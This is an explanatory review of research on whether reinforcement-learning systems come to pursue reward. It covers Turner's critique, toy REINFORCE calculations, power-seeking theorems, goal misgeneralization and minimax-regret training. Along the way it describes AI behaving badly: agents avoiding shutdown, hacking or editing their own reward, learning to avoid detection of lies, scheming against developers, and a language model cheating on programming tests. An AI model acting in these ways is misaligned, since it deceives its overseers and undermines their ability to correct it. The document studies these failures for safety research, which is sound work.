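3. Selecting systems for high reward selects them equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training.
4. Reward shaping shows that a reward can teach without stating what the designer prefers.

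Turner predicts that trained agents will not mainly value reward. He also concludes that reward is a schedule of reinforcement and should not be confused with a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. Either claim could be true without the other. A designer might use a perfect utility function as the reward and still get a system that cares about something else. A reward that does not rank outcomes sensibly might also produce a system that pursues that reward.

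### Exploration that no real agent does

Value iteration, which is guaranteed to converge, keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly updates each entry from those of neighbouring states. A large reward therefore raises the value of states further and further away, until the agent heads for it from any starting point. Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An agent that learned this way would eventually travel there and take it. People often don't, and he thinks this is partly because they have never tried the drug and so never learned to want it.

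The corridor can show how much depends on what an agent has already learned. Suppose an agent trained with REINFORCE steps right 99% of the time. Someone then removes the left-hand wall and puts a reward of 100 five cells to the left of s0. The optimal policy now goes left and earns 0.9⁴ × 100, or about 65.6. If the agent still steps right 99% of the time in the new cells, it will reach the large reward before the goal in about one run in ten billion. An untrained agent that flips a coin at each step would do so in three runs out of eight.

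Because UCRL2 is optimistic, it would also reach the reward, but it would fall into any traps too. Turner remarks that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. He concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to capable agents in the real world, "even in spirit".

### One update with REINFORCE

REINFORCE runs the current policy, records the return G, and then changes the policy's parameters θ according to

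θ ← θ + α · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The return multiplies this direction. If G is large, the whole run becomes much more likely. If G is zero, nothing changes.

We can work through an update in the corridor with the flag. Let the policy have two parameters, u for a general habit of stepping right and v for following the flag. The chance of stepping right is

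1 / (1 + e^−(u + vf)),

where f is 1 when the flag hangs on the right and −1 when it hangs on the left. Both parameters start at zero, so the agent flips a coin. On its first run it happens to walk straight to the goal, with a return of 0.81. Each step right contributes 0.5 to the gradient for u and 0.5 to the gradient for v, which makes 1.5 each for the run. With α = 0.5, both parameters rise by 0.5 × 0.81 × 1.5, or about 0.61. The chance of stepping right goes from 50% to 77%.

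If the corridor is mirrored so that the flag hangs on the left, the habit favors going right and the flag favors going left with equal strength, so the agent is again equally likely to go either way. More training in the original corridor won't change this, because every update there moves both parameters by the same amount.

The balance changes if the flag has a larger or smaller magnitude in the agent's observation. The next table replaces 1 and −1 with larger or smaller values and shows the agent after the same first run.

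| Strength of the flag signal | Steps right in the training corridor | Steps towards the flag in the mirrored corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 39% |
| 1 | 77% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |

With enough further training, all three agents walk right almost every time in the original corridor. In the mirrored one, the agent with the weak signal nearly always walks away from the flag, and the agent with the strong signal nearly always follows it. The agents received the same reward for the same behaviour, but differences in how they represent their surroundings determined which disposition became dominant.

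None of these agents receives the reward as an input, and neither parameter refers to it. This is Turner's main point about training. In his own example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the AI, strengthening whatever was guiding it at the time, which probably had to do with rubbish and bins. If the AI later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

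### Two correct descriptions of the same rule

The same formula also supports the traditional view. The expected return J is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its return. Changing θ changes only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability P is P times the gradient of log P. The logarithm of a run's probability is a sum of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment, and the environment's terms don't depend on θ. Therefore

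∇J = E[G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Each REINFORCE update strengthens the agent's tendency to repeat what it just did, in proportion to the return, and the average update points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, relied on this second description in his reply to Turner. He said that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it, even though the search is imperfect. Turner answered that this explains why something should happen without tracing how it happens. He added that the agent's own behaviour determines which experiences it learns from. The corridor with the distant reward of 100 supports his point, since the agent that steps right 99% of the time receives almost no updates that would lead it left.

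Several researchers objected that they already knew this. Evan Hubinger noted that he and his colleagues had written in 2019 that nobody knew how to produce an agent that optimises a specified reward. One of his co-authors said that their account of deceptive AI depends on training reinforcing whatever computations are already there. Turner granted that others had understood more than he first thought, but he still objected to calling the reward an "objective". Another participant suggested distinguishing what the learning algorithm optimises from what the policy optimises, which resolves most of the dispute. REINFORCE adjusts the policy towards higher expected return on its training runs, but the resulting policy may follow flags, walk right or pursue reward.

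Shaping gives Turner another reason to deny that reward expresses the designer's preferences. If s0 has a potential of 1 and every other cell has a potential of 0, the straight walk has a return of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, and nobody could infer the designer's preferences from that number. If the first run goes straight to the goal, the update lowers the chance of stepping right from 50% to 43%, even though no run could have gone better. Over many runs the effect cancels out, because the potential reduces every run's return by 1.

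But this is not enough to establish Turner's conclusion. Shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the reward function as a whole still expresses a preference between policies, even if a single reward doesn't. Bowling and colleagues showed that some preferences correspond exactly to a Markov reward, and Hubinger observed that people often write rewards as objectives. Turner is right that a policy-gradient learner uses these numbers only to weight updates. But the update rule doesn't prevent a designer from also using them to express a goal, so whether they express one depends on the designer.

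### What is left of the theorems

If reward does not determine what a trained system pursues, then preserving the optimal policy set doesn't guarantee good learned values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment already gave some reason to think so, since potentials that left the optimal policies unchanged produced agents that behaved very differently. A small distance between the proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee good values either, since all three agents in the table above trained on the true reward itself and one learned to walk away from the flag.

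An agent can also learn good values when the optimal policy is bad. Suppose the reward of 100 to the left of the corridor is a programming error. The optimal policy for the faulty reward never reaches the goal, but the trained agent goes there on nearly every run, as the designer wanted. Its regret under the faulty reward is about 65, but that isn't evidence that it learned bad values.

The theorems remain true, but Turner objects to the assumptions behind applying them. The theorems do describe some agents, such as UCRL2, which is built to pursue reward. Turner accepts something similar for AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that plans to maximise reward, but he denies that training a real system leads towards such an agent.

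A regret bound also constrains behaviour whatever goes on inside the system. If a bound held for a neural network across many situations, including ones where the agent must repeatedly choose between the reward and the task, the agent would have to choose the reward nearly every time. That would make it a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition. The bounds for UCRL2 and UCBVI are tabular, so they don't imply this about neural networks. The objection is therefore right that the existing theorems can't be used to predict what a neural network will value, but it leaves open what a theorem about neural networks might show.

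### Theorems about power

Turner was also criticising his own earlier work. Filan (2021) interviewed him about *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. The paper addresses an old worry in AI safety, that agents with very different goals would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off because both help with almost any goal. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open.

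A small example shows how the symmetry works. An agent can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a hall and settle in one of three rooms. It is patient enough that only the reward of its final state matters. If a reward function makes being off the best of the four final states, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best, and the agent stays on. The same swap works for each room, so every reward function that favours switching off has three counterparts that favour staying on. If a designer's reward is equally likely to be any of these four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times out of four.

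Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, told Turner at the time that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. He compared an optimal policy stored as a table to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. He also said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the game StarCraft but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it would not take over the world.

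Turner defended the theorems as a simplified first step. He added that an agent can avoid shutdown without being optimal, as long as it notices that some available plan serves its goal better than being off. People can usually find such a plan, he argued, so a more intelligent agent should too.

Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) disputes the assumption that AI systems trained with reinforcement learning will seek to maximise reward, and says this idea led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power. He still thinks the theorems show something about agents that plan with goals of their own. In the example, this would mean replacing the designer's reward for each room with how much the agent itself wants to be there. The result holds equally well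 after this change, and Turner's remark about agents that merely notice a better plan still applies. But the result then takes the agent's learned values as given and cannot explain where they came from.

Even then, three out of four is a count, and turning it into a probability requires assuming which goals training favours. Turner's 2024 memo criticises a similar step in arguments that AI systems will scheme against their developers. An astronomical number of functions fit 992 examples of four-digit addition, and nearly all of them fail on other sums, yet networks trained on those examples do well on other sums. Vanessa Kosoy, who wants safety guarantees in the form of regret bounds, objected that a count is still a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't know how a learner works. Researchers expect networks to add correctly because they spent decades selecting methods that generalise,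 but they have no comparable record for aligned behaviour in highly capable systems.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind, including later theorems by other researchers. Turner himself now questions their focus on optimal policies, because he thinks the optimal policy for a training reward is a poor guide to the trained system.

### When the optimum is bad

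Kosoy also defends studying optimal policies. She concedes that nobody can prove deep learning reaches them, but reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to raise reward. If a system would be misaligned even when learning works as intended, errors in learning are very unlikely to make it aligned while leaving it capable. She compares relying on such errors to hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon *because* the engineers' equations are wrong.

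Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems that would learn roughly as a brain does, thinks that a faulty reward and a failure to learn that reward can sometimes cancel out and prevent a bad outcome. Suppose a long sequence of actions would let an AI hack into its own memory and set its reward as high as possible. The AI may never come across the sequence by chance. By the time it understands that the sequence exists, it may avoid it for the same reason that people avoid addictive drugs: they can foresee that the drug would change what they want. The AI then never experiences the hack and never learns to want it. Byrnes offers this only as a reason to consider such arguments case by case.

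Kosoy replied that avoiding one particular disaster doesn't prevent the others. If the reward matches people's intentions only in training, what the system learns depends on its built-in bias, probably toward simple patterns, and human values are much less simple than "certain bits in the input". A rocket with a faulty navigation system probably won't hit the wrong target it was aimed at, but that doesn't make it likely to land where the engineers wanted.

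In the corridor, an agent that has learned to walk right will almost never find a mistaken reward of 100 five cells to the left. But every agent that reaches the goal enters s1 on the way and collects the bonus of 0.5, and an agent that wanders back can collect it again. This suggests that the optimal policy is a useful warning about reward errors that agents encounter repeatedly in ordinary behaviour, because those errors will affect training. When an error takes a long and unusual plan to exploit, much more depends on how the system explores and the values it already has.

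### Reward as a tool for shaping values

Ngo agrees with Turner about optimal policies but disputes the advice Turner drew from the argument. Turner recommended that researchers stop looking for rewards that are safe to maximise and ask instead how to grow good cognition inside the system. Ngo called this an overcorrection, because improving the reward is one of the few ways developers can move a system towards better cognition, and probably the most powerful. He wrote that samples from the reward function shape the system's motivations, even though the function doesn't define them. In his view, developers should therefore worry less about a reward's extreme optima, which never come up in training, and more about the pressures the reward creates as the system learns.

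Turner answered that he didn't know how particular rewards lead to particular kinds of cognition, so he couldn't tell whether a change to a reward was an improvement. The updates in the corridor illustrate the difficulty. No reward for behaviour in the original corridor can favour following the flag over walking right, so the updates favoured it only because of the strength of the signal. A developer could separate the two by also rewarding the agent in mirrored corridors, but would first have to suspect that the agent might confuse them.

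*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme that Turner helped start, proposes that rewards lead to values by strengthening many small computations, each active only in certain situations. On this view, a baby who gets a lollipop on its tongue becomes more likely to repeat whatever its brain was doing shortly before, such as reaching for a bright red disc. Because the brain assigns credit crudely, the child acquires many rough stand-ins for what was rewarding. These grow into larger units, called shards, that steer behaviour and eventually bargain with one another. On this account, someone who turns down a lucrative job for fear of becoming selfish is protecting present shards from a future one.

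The overview presents this as a research programme whose experiments have not yet been run, and says it will probably fail. It has no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from old mistakes, even though the brain's reward circuits should have no access to their improved understanding. Turner has since become less attached to the approach because he now expects the most important systems to be language models with tools.

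Byrnes draws the opposite practical lesson from much the same view in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He notes that the reward function is a tiny part of a program's code but has a huge effect on what the program does. If developers reverse the signs of AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing at Othello, training will make it better and better at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

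Byrnes calls the problem hard because "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" are the same reward, since the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie. Developers intend to teach honesty, but a system could learn to avoid detection. *Reward Function Design* suggests that rewards based only on visible behaviour will always have this weakness. Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids it partly by basing some rewards on what a person is thinking, so people can feel ashamed of a lie nobody has noticed.

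Byrnes doesn't assume that an agent values its reward function. He studies systems that plan with a model of the world. In these systems, a learned value function evaluates plans before the agent acts, and the reward arrives only afterwards. When a person decides against taking an addictive drug, their value function rates the plan poorly, even though taking it would produce reward. Some people go further and take medication that blocks the drug's pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Byrnes adds that this should worry programmers, because an AI might do the same to a reward function they had carefully designed.

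Continued training brings the value function closer to the reward. Stopping too early may leave the agent with a crude idea of what to pursue, while training for too long may lead it to also value outcomes the reward favors by mistake, such as human approval obtained by force. The discussion under *Reward Function Design* adds that if developers could write the motivation they want as perfect code, they could put it directly into the planner and would not need a reward. A good reward may therefore look quite different from the values it is meant to teach, and theorems that measure its distance from a true reward would not capture what makes it good.

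### Will trained systems pursue reward?

Christiano's main objection to Turner's forecast is that reward and task rarely match perfectly in training. Suppose a fault in the grading code moves the reward from the goal to a different exit in one run in twenty, and a status line on the screen shows which exit has the reward. An agent that always goes to the goal collects the reward in 95% of runs, while one that reads the status line and follows it collects the reward every time. Reward now favours the second policy, and training can find it without unusual exploration. Christiano expects training to favour policies that take reward into account once a system models the world well enough.

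Byrnes replied that an agent's first experiences may teach it to want the task, reward, or both. If it wants the task and soon becomes clever enough to foresee how training would change it, it may avoid experiences that would make it want reward instead. Turner imagined a similar agent, one that has learned to want raspberries and avoids a blueberry worth 100 times the reward. One critic predicted that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry, because a model that could foresee the large update would also predict the large reward. The critic offered this as a bet and reported no experiment.

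The analogy with evolution is just as inconclusive. Turner argues that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but didn't produce creatures that pursue it, so selecting for something doesn't by itself create agents that want it. Christiano thinks that people have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. He also doubts that human desires come from reinforcement learning alone.

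Turner's restriction to model-free training excludes fewer systems than it seems to. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in which a simple network learns by REINFORCE that the left of two levers gives a reward. If the levers swap after training, it keeps pulling the left one. But a network with memory, trained in the same way on levers that sometimes swap and shown its past rewards, changes levers after a few failures, with no further updates. A model-free algorithm has produced a system that tracks reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more, which refutes any claim that such training cannot produce reward-directed behaviour. The example doesn't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is also the task.

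The variety of training tasks also affects what a system learns. In the corridor, the flag and the habit of going right were reinforced equally because they always appeared together. Suppose instead that a system trains on ten different tasks, with one parameter for "do what scores" and a separate parameter for each task's goal. If every task contributes one update of equal size, the general parameter ends up ten times as large as any of the others. When a task's goal and its score later favour different actions, the system follows the score. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad curriculum could favour reward-based thinking in this way, though it would select just as strongly for doing the tasks.

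More recent work develops the idea. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the principle that motivations spread in training if they lead to behaviour that gets them selected. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means, but notes that the same reasons make several related goals plausible. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that learning in one environment has to carry over to others, and that motivations may have an advantage if they help a system find better strategies sooner. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that the model leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them. It also stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes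 in deployment, which was Turner's point about selection.

In 2022 Turner saw little reason to expect an agent to start thinking about reward early in training. He asked why an agent that learns to put rubbish away in a blue room would think about reward any more than about blue walls. In 2025 he added that he had not understood how much pretraining changes this. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them that the model already has. He now says that RLHF may well do so, and that the question should be tested by experiment.

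One such experiment points against Turner's original forecast. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a run without safety training, an OpenAI model's behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded as reinforcement learning went on. The paper's measure doesn't distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that pursue it for some further purpose, and neither does Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only what the agent chooses. His claim that agents will not *intrinsically* value reward could still be true, but a developer who wants the model to do the task when the grader prefers something else would have much the same problem either way.

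As a forecast, the argument shows that training for reward need not produce a system that pursues reward. It gives little reason to think such a system is unlikely, and even less when the model already knows what a grader is and trains on many tasks that share little except a score.

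## Training against worst-case regret so that systems learn the intended goal

In the corridor with the flag, a system that has learned to walk right earns full reward in training, so training doesn't correct it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in trained neural networks. One of them used CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts on the far left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for the coin on the far right. Standard algorithms learn to play it almost perfectly if they train on enough levels.

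Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was exactly what the designers intended, and the agent had collected nearly all of it in training, so its regret in training was close to zero.

They also looked at what the agent had learned instead. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic's estimates of return were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

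When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near one corner of a maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area that could hold the cheese was quite large. The amount of variety needed in training depends on the game, and the designer has to know which feature to vary.

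### Levels that tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask whether training with a different objective could find the informative levels without anyone identifying them first. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with a particular layout and cheese location. The reward expresses the intended goal, but the agent may instead learn an accidental one. They call this a proxy goal, although, unlike a proxy reward, it is not used for training.

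In most training levels, every policy that is best for the accidental goal is also best for the intended one, so training on those levels cannot discourage the accidental goal. In a few levels, which we can call "telling" levels, some policy that is best for the accidental goal falls short of the best intended return by more than a constant C. Telling levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

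Suppose 1 training corridor in 1,000 is mirrored, with the flag on the left. An agent that follows the flag averages a return of 0.81. An agent that always walks right earns 0.81 in 999 corridors and nothing in the mirrored one, for an average of 0.80919. It fails every corridor that distinguishes the two behaviors but loses only 0.1% of its return. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and can easily leave a loss this small uncorrected. If 9 corridors in 10 are mirrored after deployment, the agent that always walks right averages 0.081.

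The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this calculation. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the accidental goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of intended return there. The theorem does not model the learner, so it shows that this policy exists but not whether training will find it.

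The small gap matters because an average dilutes losses in rare levels. If telling levels make up a fraction α of all levels, a policy with average regret of at most ε can still have average regret as high as ε/α on the telling levels. If 1 in 1,000 levels is telling, a designer would have to bring the overall average down to 0.00001 to guarantee an average regret of no more than 0.01 on those levels.

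### Making the largest regret small

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level. For a policy π and a level θ, define

G(π, θ) = max over π' of J(π', θ) − J(π, θ),

where J(π, θ) is the expected return in that level. This is the return a finished policy gives up compared with the best policy for the level. Unlike cumulative regret, it leaves out whatever the agent lost while learning. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy whose largest G over all levels is as small as possible. In the corridors, the agent that walks right has a largest regret of 0.81, and the one that follows the flag has 0. It makes no difference how rare the mirrored corridor is, as long as it is among the levels.

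The second theorem assumes finitely many levels, states and actions, and a policy that can see which level it is in. If the policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, then its expected return is within ε of the best possible under every distribution over those levels, including the one in deployment. The theorem puts no condition on α, and the designer doesn't need to know the accidental goal.

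Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level and so has zero regret everywhere. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level. Its average regret across levels is then also at most ε.

Stated this way, the theorem is close to a tautology, because a policy that does well in every level does well in every mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies that nearly achieve minimax regret are safe under every possible shift. The designer no longer has to guess how often each level should appear in training, but training now requires a search for the level where the current policy has the highest regret. If the search comes within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. A search that misses the mirrored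 corridor has an η of 0.81, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The assumption that the policy can see the level also matters. Suppose a prize worth 1 is hidden behind one of two identical doors in two levels, a different door in each, and is in plain sight in a third. Choosing a door at random gives a regret of 0.5, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. An agent could therefore miss the visible prize half the time and still satisfy the objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can stagnate as a result. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the search keeps returning levels where it cannot improve. The paper proposes a stricter objective, and an algorithm for it that continued learning where the ordinary method stopped.

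Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, fails when some levels are impossible, for example because a wall cuts off the cheese. Every policy earns zero in an impossible level, so every policy has the same worst case. Regret there is also zero, so training on high regret avoids these levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on low returns, impossible mazes filled around 80% of the collection of levels for most settings, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes they sampled from. The agents did badly in all kinds of maze.

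### Searching for the levels where an agent fails

Methods for this search already existed, called unsupervised environment design. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes them as representing the environment by parameters, such as the size of a grid, and adapting those parameters during training to what the agent can do. According to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), the PAIRED method cast this as a contest over regret between the agent and a level designer. Later methods reused good levels, and still later ones edited them. Their inventors wanted faster learning and more capable agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the same methods affect which goal an agent learns.

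The experiments used two regret-based methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Some of the time it samples new levels from the training distribution, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the regret and stores the levels where it is highest. The rest of the time it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. ACCEL does the same, but also makes a dozen small changes to each level it has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, and keeps the altered levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into one that showed whether the agent had learned the intended goal.

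Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return. In practice, the estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return. If the agent has never reached the cheese in some maze, both returns are zero, so the estimate is zero and the method discards the maze, even though the true regret may be near its maximum. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also computed the best return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in small mazes but rarely elsewhere.

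### Results in three mazes

The experiments used PPO agents, each controlling a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze, and varied the share of telling levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The baseline was domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn at random from the fixed distribution. The last column gives the share of telling levels at which domain randomization began to produce agents with the intended goal.

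| Rewarded goal | Accidental goal | Ordinary levels | Telling levels | Share the baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the baseline agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in telling levels they competently navigated to the corner or the dish.

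The adversarial methods needed fewer telling levels in most cases. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of them worked with 1% telling levels, and some worked with less. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every share above zero. At the lowest share, a run in one of the cheese mazes samples only about 16 telling levels among some 1.6 million, so the method must have found them and made more by editing them.

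Adversarial training took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training, because the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether longer ordinary training would do as well, using the maze with the dish, where the baseline had done best. The baseline improved somewhat, but after 1.5 billion steps it was still less robust than most of the adversarial methods were within 200 million.

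The failures follow from how the search works. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than the baseline on keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the levels that reveal which goal an agent has learned, so the agent seldom achieves a high return there by luck, and the estimated regret stays too low. Even in the simpler mazes, some trained agents failed to collect the cheese when it was in particular places. Replay alone can't help if the training distribution contains no revealing levels, since it can only store levels it has sampled. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only after the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, which in effect put the revealing levels back.

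In the maze with the dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once, to make the wrong goal easier to learn. With the dish encoded once, all methods were fairly robust, even with few telling levels. More copies made the baseline much worse but hardly affected the adversarial methods. The strength of the flag signal similarly affected the REINFORCE agents in the corridor, where every update came from levels that couldn't separate the two goals. Telling levels make the outcome depend less on how strongly the input encodes each feature.

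### Better estimates, and the order of training

Work from 2026 has mostly tried to improve the estimate of regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find that current estimates miss difficult levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They report better results with a new estimate and with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback. They aim to improve general performance in unfamiliar levels, but the weakness they address is the same one that made ACCEL fail on keys and chests.

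*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability instead of regret, favouring those the agent solves some of the time. This avoids having to know the best return, but it could be a poor substitute for addressing goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and reaches the cheese only when it lies on the way, will always fail many of the levels that distinguish the two goals. Those levels have the highest regret and hardly any learnability. In 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralization.

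Levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals might also work less well if they come late in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered every agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though nothing in training had determined these choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the rest.

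The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. They still preferred features of the first target after the second stage, and when both targets shared a feature, the agent valued the new target's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For some pairs of targets, reversing the order of the stages changed the final preferences significantly. The second stage contained only the new target, so an agent lost no reward by keeping its old preference. An adversary that could put both targets in one maze could make that preference reduce the agent's reward. Brown and Young did not try this, so their results don't show how much of the old preference such training would remove.

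They found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Designers can't rely on a general rule to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue, which is a reason to want a training method that doesn't need such a rule.

### Goals that no level separates

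Minimax regret constrains learned values, at least as they show in behaviour, when a designer can generate situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals and reward behaviour correctly in them. An agent with low regret in every corridor has to follow the flag, whatever its network looks like inside. Training aims directly for low worst-case regret, but how closely it gets there is an open question.

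The guarantee covers only the levels in the designer's space. If every corridor in that space has exactly one flag, and it is always red, then following the flag and following anything red have the same regret on every level, so no adversary can find a level that distinguishes them. An agent may still behave well outside the space. In a test by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the levels that distinguished finding the cheese from going to the corner had the cheese only in a limited area around the corner, yet some adversarially trained agents went on to find it anywhere in the maze. The theorem gives no reason to expect this result, which depends on how those networks generalise.

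Reward itself is the hardest unintended goal to rule out, because in every one of these mazes the cheese comes with the reward. A mouse that wanted the reward would therefore have no more regret than one that wanted the cheese. Turner's point that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it applies to the worst level as much as to the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will also make more capable adversaries. A better adversary would search the space of levels more thoroughly, but that would not help if no level in the space separates the cheese from the reward.

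If the situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy arise only after deployment, the agent needs another source of information. It could ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar, as Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal after training with the coin always at the right-hand end and then continuing to learn, without reward, in levels with the coin elsewhere.

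Regret is also a crude measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparisons with the optimum can't distinguish a missed opportunity from a disaster. They propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. Suppose an agent fails to build something worth 1 in one level and destroys an existing object worth 1 in another. Its regret is 1 in both, so an adversary that ranks levels by regret would rank them equally.

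All of this assumes the reward is correct, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in precisely the rare situations their method seeks out. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses the separate problem of optimising a flawed proxy.) Suppose that in 1 corridor in 1,000 a fault rewards the agent for reaching the end without the flag, and a light shows that the fault is present. An agent that ignores the light and follows the flag loses 0.1% of its average return, so ordinary training might well leave its behaviour unchanged. But its regret in the faulty corridor is 0.81, so a regret-seeking adversary would find that corridor and replay it until the agent learned to watch the light and abandon the flag.

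## Language models that learn different things from the same reward

Unlike an agent in a maze, which usually starts training with a random network, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, cheating and exams before anyone rewards it, so it can connect a new lesson to what it has already learned. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 kept the reward or the training answers the same and changed only the prompt or the starting model. The trained models still behaved differently, sometimes in opposite ways.

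Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers give the model a prompt and a finished response, then adjust the model to make that response more likely. This is the REINFORCE update with a return of 1 for every example, except that the developers choose the examples. In reinforcement learning the model learns only from responses it produces itself, and this difference sometimes matters.

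### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to teach a model to cheat by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by writing code to fit the tests instead of solving the problem.

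A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem, used a second model to filter out the cheats, and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest examples.

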